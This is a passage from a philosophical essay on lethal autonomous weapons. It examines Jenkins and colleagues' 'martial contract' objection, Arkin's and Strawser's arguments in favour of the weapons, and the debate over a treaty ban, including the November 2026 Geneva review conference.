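Step 3 depends on what a permission is. Someone who is permitted to do something may also choose not to do it, and must be able to judge when to hold back. For example, a landlord may evict a tenant who owes rent, but she can also see a reason to wait if the tenant has fallen seriously ill. Small children, dogs and power lathes cannot make such judgments. By the same reasoning, an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic killers against them.

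Step 4 is the most contentious. Even if a machine behaved exactly as a responsible person would, the authors think it could not distinguish moral rules from the rules of a game or the rules for matching shirts and ties. To appreciate why a man's life matters to him, I must first find that my own life matters to me. I learn this partly by understanding that I will die, and partly by caring about projects that I chose and worked at, including those that failed. A machine could log everything it had done without any sense of its own history. In this respect, the authors consider it worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

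They admit that they are sceptical that a machine could feel anything, and step 4 would be open to doubt if one could. They do not limit the permission to kill to humans, and a machine with a life of its own to lose might qualify. This partly answers Heller, who later criticised arguments that find autonomous weapons unacceptable because the weapons are not human. Brand is stricter, arguing that a moral duty requires each party to be able to imagine changing places with the other, and that no machine, however advanced, will ever be concerned with mortality as humans are.

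The authors offer examples from civilian life for step 6. A client who lets her accountant read her financial records has not permitted him to send them to another firm. An executive cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Similarly, a wounded volunteer has no good reason to resent the enemy soldier who shot him, but he can reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to do it.

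### The missile officer and the drone pilot

A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills. According to Skerker and colleagues, he does not wrong them, because he makes the decision that enemy soldiers have permitted him to make and is able to understand its seriousness. He knows that his own people are also vulnerable to attack, and that the people he targets value their lives as much as he values his. Skerker and colleagues accept that experienced soldiers can kill without great emotion, and they do not require him to know anyone's biography, as long as he has the capacity to understand what he is doing.

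The same reasoning covers drone pilots, though the paper does not discuss them. When a soldier fires a gun, the soldier, not the gun, targets the enemy, however far the bullet travels. Likewise, a pilot in Arizona who fires at a man in Afghanistan is the one targeting him, and has permission to do so. If software aboard the same aircraft chose the man, nobody with that permission would have chosen him.

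In 2016, Jenkins and Purves called the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They compared the attacker's relationship to the target, and a missile officer's relationship to people he cannot see may be no closer than that of an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. In 2020, they and Skerker did distinguish the two kinds of weapons, based on who does the targeting.

The new distinction is clearer for drones than for some other weapons. Suppose one officer fires a missile at a barracks without knowing who is inside, while another sends a machine into a valley to kill any enemy soldiers it finds. Both have chosen a place and a kind of victim. The authors have to say, plausibly, that the machine's search involves a further choice of targets and the missile's flight does not. A simple landmine is a harder case, because it makes no real choice, but the soldier who laid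 it did not choose who would step on it either.

### Tool or agent

A referee raised a dilemma for the argument. If the machine is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is a tool, and the officer who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be able to weigh human lives against military gains, which makes it a moral agent. Soldiers can then give up their right not to be killed by it, as they do with each other. Either way, nobody has delegated the killing to something that lacks permission to kill.

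The authors accept the point about simple machines, which oddly means that an objection to sophisticated autonomous weapons does not apply to crude ones. They reply that sophisticated machines do not need moral understanding to follow the rules well. They repeat the 2015 point that a machine without moral judgment could still break the rules less often than soldiers do, because it would make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Such a machine could then choose targets without being able to bear duties.

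This is a good answer to the claim that performance proves agency, but a less convincing reason to think that the machine is more than a tool. A shell that corrected its own course for the wind would also make fewer practical mistakes, but nobody would say that the gunner had outsourced the killing to it. The authors describe the machine's agency as "intermediate" but don't say where such agency begins.

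The authors do exclude one alternative, Robillard's view that the designers make the weapon's decisions in advance. They reply that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise soldiers could permissibly attack an elderly, retired engineer because he had helped design an aircraft thirty years before. But this reply doesn't exclude the commander, who is a duty-bearer and has the enemy's permission to attack.

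### Repairing the earlier objections

Skerker and colleagues claim that the martial contract also explains what was right in objections they had found inadequate. One objection was that no one is responsible when a machine kills, but it was unclear why this should matter if the machine never made a mistake. On their account, the absence of a responsible agent shows that the soldier was killed by something that was not a duty-bearer to whom he had given up his right not to be killed. This applies to every soldier the machine kills, including those a human could lawfully have shot.

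Sparrow's argument about respect had seemed vulnerable because an accurate autonomous weapons system (AWS) would give soldiers who surrendered more assurance that they wouldn't be killed unjustly. The authors now say that accuracy cannot remove the disrespect, since "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets."

The right-reasons argument depended on whether most soldiers act from good motives. The 2020 version does not, because a soldier needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons and does not have to use it. The drawback is that the racist soldier, whose motives were supposed to be troubling in 2015, seems to pass the new test as long as he can recognise his enemy's worth.

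### The raid again

All of this presupposes the moral equality of combatants, a doctrine still in dispute, as Barry and Christie describe in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*. Its most influential critic, Jeff McMahan, argues that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. If McMahan is correct, they keep that right against all invaders, human or otherwise. Skerker has defended the traditional view at book length, but only some of the 2020 paper's authors endorse it. The paper says it doesn't need to prove the doctrine because it aims to explain an aversion, which people who believe in the doctrine would feel even if it were false. That is true of the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the aversion is justified.

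The explanation is incomplete, since the authors leave aside the more complex argument they would need for conscripts. One of the authors, who is not named, also does not share the feeling that death by robot is especially horrible.

If the doctrine is correct, the raid has to be judged differently than it was in 2016. The officer who sends machines wrongs every enemy soldier they kill in the command post, although troops could have killed the same men without wronging them. Skerker and colleagues think civilians also accept some risk from foreign armies that observe proportionality, but only from agents who understand the value of the lives they endanger. Sending soldiers would therefore kill ten villagers without wronging any of them, while sending machines would kill four and wrong them all.

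The authors do not say whether an objection of this kind outweighs better outcomes, so the officer could accept their whole argument and still send the machines. In 2016, Jenkins and Purves could have said that sending them was consistent with respect. On the 2020 view, using the machines to save the six villagers would disrespect everyone the machines kill.

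## A ban, regulation and Ronald Arkin's case for the weapons

Jenkins has said less about whether states should ban or regulate autonomous weapons than about whether the weapons are moral. States drafting a treaty have to decide about every raid in advance, including raids by armies that care little about villagers, whereas an officer planning one raid can weigh the lives of six villagers against the objection to sending machines. Jenkins's fullest remarks on a treaty come from the 2017 and 2021 interviews, and they support international agreements more clearly than a ban.

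### The campaign's two grounds

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on 22 April 2013. According to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign still asks visitors to sign a petition for a treaty ban, and it describes its policy as a call for new international law to ensure human control over force. The second demand is looser, because a law could protect human control by restricting how armies use the weapons without banning all of them.

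Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015), which criticizes the campaign, reports two arguments for the ban. One is that the machines might be unable to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the law requires. The other is that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crosses a moral line and threatens human dignity.

These grounds resemble two arguments for banning weapons that Jenkins described on Flash Forward. One is that armies cannot confine a weapon's effects to legitimate targets, which he said is true of nuclear, biological and incendiary weapons. The other is that a weapon does something horrible to its victims even if they are all soldiers, as flamethrowers do. States have also acted on the second argument, by banning blinding lasers. Jenkins called this a "bizarre paradox", since soldiers may kill an enemy but may not blind him. Still, the laser ban is a useful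 precedent for the campaign because it shows that states will sometimes outlaw a weapon for reasons unrelated to civilians.

### Arkin's case

Ronald Arkin's case for the weapons mainly answers the campaign's first objection to them. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, his case starts from the claim that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, fatigue and anger, which machines do not feel.

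A machine also has no life to protect. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night. If a soldier waits to find out whether the driver is lost or carrying a bomb, she may die, so she may be justified in firing early. A machine could wait, and if the driver did have a bomb, the army would lose only equipment. This advantage depends on commanders accepting that loss, and an army with few robots might program them to shoot first. A remotely piloted drone has the same advantage, because its pilot is not at the checkpoint.

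Arkin also proposed programming the relevant parts of the law of armed conflict into the machine, so that it would hold its fire rather than carry out an unlawful attack, even if an officer had ordered it. A soldier under the same order might obey from fear of punishment. But the machine would hold its fire only if it classified the attack as unlawful. If its sensors or its officers mistook a wedding party for a militia, its rules would not prevent the attack. The safeguard therefore depends on the same ability to discriminate that the campaign doubts.

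In 2013 Arkin preferred a moratorium on the weapons to a ban. The moratorium would last until it was clear whether the machines could reduce civilian casualties, and he was open to a ban if they could not. For now, this is fairly close to what the campaign wants. Arkin and the campaign would disagree if the machines turned out to be better than soldiers, because the moratorium would then have served its purpose but the campaign's second ground would still apply.

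### Strawser and unnecessary risk

Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they protect the army's own soldiers. In 2010 Bradley Strawser, later Jenkins's co-author, defended remotely piloted drones with what he called the Principle of Unnecessary Risk. Roughly, a commander pursuing a good aim should not expose soldiers to lethal danger that the aim does not require. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Strawser sees drones as the latest in a long series of weapons, from spears to tanks and planes, that have moved soldiers further from harm. The argument applies only to a just war, since an army with no right to fight should not be sending soldiers at all.

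In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were sympathetic to extending the principle to autonomous weapons. If it is wrong to send a squad into a defended building when a drone could do the job, it seems equally wrong to send one when an autonomous machine could.

However, the extension supports less than it may seem to. A drone pilot in Arizona is already out of danger, so replacing her with software makes no one safer. The principle favours an autonomous weapon mainly when remote control would fail, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link, and the alternative is to send infantry. It also helps a commander choose only among acceptable methods, so a general cannot defend poison gas by pointing out that it spares his own men. Someone who thinks that using autonomous weapons wrongs everyone targeted will therefore want that objection answered before the principle is applied. But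 if the objection is only pro tanto, protecting soldiers' lives may outweigh it.

Protecting soldiers may also make war more attractive. Kelsey Atherton, a reporter on military technology, said on the podcast that commanders and politicians seem more likely to encourage violence when it appears less risky. If machines halved the deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, more people would die overall. Jenkins made a teaching video about whether drones make wars more frequent, but its published summary doesn't include an answer.

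### Between Arkin and the campaign

Jenkins is closer to Arkin on the campaign's first ground. Like Arkin, he expects that machines could avoid many of the mistakes soldiers make. He told Conn that machines were probably not yet reliable enough to identify legitimate targets in the heat of battle, but he treated this as a problem engineers might solve.

On the second ground, Jenkins is closer to the campaign. A robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly would meet Arkin's standard but would still face the objections of 2015 and 2020. Unlike the campaign, which treats using such weapons as always wrong, Jenkins and his co-authors say that saving enough lives could outweigh their objections.

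Jenkins has also been less willing than the campaign to move from moral unease to a prohibition. On Flash Forward he said he had spent nearly a decade testing arguments for prohibiting the weapons, one after another. When an argument fails, he said, "We're going to have to keep looking." He considered it progress to learn which arguments are bad. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but campaigners have to decide what to demand while the arguments are still being tested.

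Sparrow was more willing to draw a political conclusion. In *Robots and Respect* he admitted that the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics had sometimes claimed, but he still thought it strong enough to justify demanding that states prohibit their development and deployment. He and Jenkins therefore disagree partly about how secure a moral argument must be before it can support a ban.

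### What Jenkins has said about a ban

In the 2017 interview, Conn worried that rich countries would have autonomous weapons and poor countries would be their targets. Jenkins agreed that this was a real concern but called it secondary, because someone could hold it while seeing nothing intrinsically wrong with letting a machine decide who dies. Such a person might prefer a world in which nobody has the weapons to one in which a few states use them to dominate the rest. Jenkins said this "could very well be my position" and that he was very sympathetic to it.

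This is the closest he came in either interview to endorsing a case for a ban, and it does not depend on any of the objections in his papers. The case would weaken if the weapons became cheap enough for every country to own. It also compares a world without the weapons to a world with them, and a treaty would produce the first only if the countries that could build the weapons complied.

Jenkins thought treaties could influence even states that refuse to join them. The United States has not signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but he expected that if American forces used such mines they would face roughly the criticism that a signatory would. He also thought such norms were fragile. Western scientists had an informal understanding that nobody would modify the genes of human embryos, and then Chinese scientists announced that they had done so. He concluded that states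 should work hard for agreements that were "not just toothless and not just informal" on technologies of this importance, including autonomous weapons. He did not say whether those agreements should ban the weapons or regulate them.

The other guest, the lawyer Matt Scherer, discussed accountability. Existing law settles when a soldier, a commander or a state must answer for a military decision. Scherer thought that machines that learn in the field would blur this, and that it seemed almost unfair to blame a manufacturer for what a machine had learned after leaving its control. If there was no complete ban, he wanted specific rules about who was responsible. He also feared an arms race in speed, in which only one autonomous weapon could react quickly enough to stop another, and human soldiers would be like archers in the Second World War.

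By 2021 Jenkins was concerned about the timing of a ban. "If they're going to be banned," he said on Flash Forward, "I think they have to be banned before they see battle." He thought no powerful state would sign a ban once it had seen the weapons' advantages. He described a race between the people lobbying for a ban and the people building the weapons. He was speaking conditionally and did not say in this remark that states should ban them.

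It would also be too strong as a general rule about weapons, since armies had used landmines for decades before the Ottawa Treaty. But the countries that gave up landmines may have thought they were losing little. Ryan Calo, a law professor who also appeared on the podcast, said that limits on weapons tend to depend on how effective the weapons are, and that no political pressure would stop the American military from adopting robots that gave other countries an advantage. If Calo is right, the landmine treaty is a weaker precedent for limiting autonomous weapons the more effective they are.

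### The treaty talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Decisions require consensus, so any one member can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

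Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the week. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the proposed protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference was gone.

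Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result, but news reports describe the same outcome. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

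Countries other than Russia also resisted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Austria, Ireland and Belgium, which had wanted firm rules, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

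The period in which Jenkins thought a ban possible may be ending. Activists told ABC News that armies had already deployed drones that can strike targets independently in some instances, though not yet widely. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and secured the Ottawa Treaty. Russia and the United States would probably not join a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, so its effect on them would depend on the kind of informal pressure that Jenkins considered real but fragile.

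### Why the moral objection does not settle the matter

Someone could accept everything Jenkins and his co-authors say against autonomous weapons and still oppose a ban. A ban would forbid the machines even in a raid where they would save enough civilians to outweigh the objection. It might also be signed only by conscientious states, in which case the armies most likely to use the machines to spare civilians would give them up and the others would keep them. The article on the Blog of the APA opposes a ban without concluding that states should, all things considered, use the weapons.

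Someone could also reject the moral objection and still support a ban. The Ottawa Treaty forbids anti-personnel landmines even in marked and fenced fields, where they need not endanger civilians. A treaty that permitted mines whenever an army was careful would let each army judge whether it was being careful. Similarly, if a treaty permitted autonomous weapons whenever they would save enough lives, each army would estimate the lives saved itself, usually in wartime and in secret. A flat ban might work better even if it ruled out some permissible uses.

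The choice between banning the weapons and regulating them also depends on which objection one wants to meet. Confining the machines to areas without civilians would address much of the worry about discrimination, but not the in-principle objection. Requiring a person to decide on each attack would address both, but it would give up any advantage the machines gain by acting faster than people can, and it would achieve little if that person approved targets out of habit.
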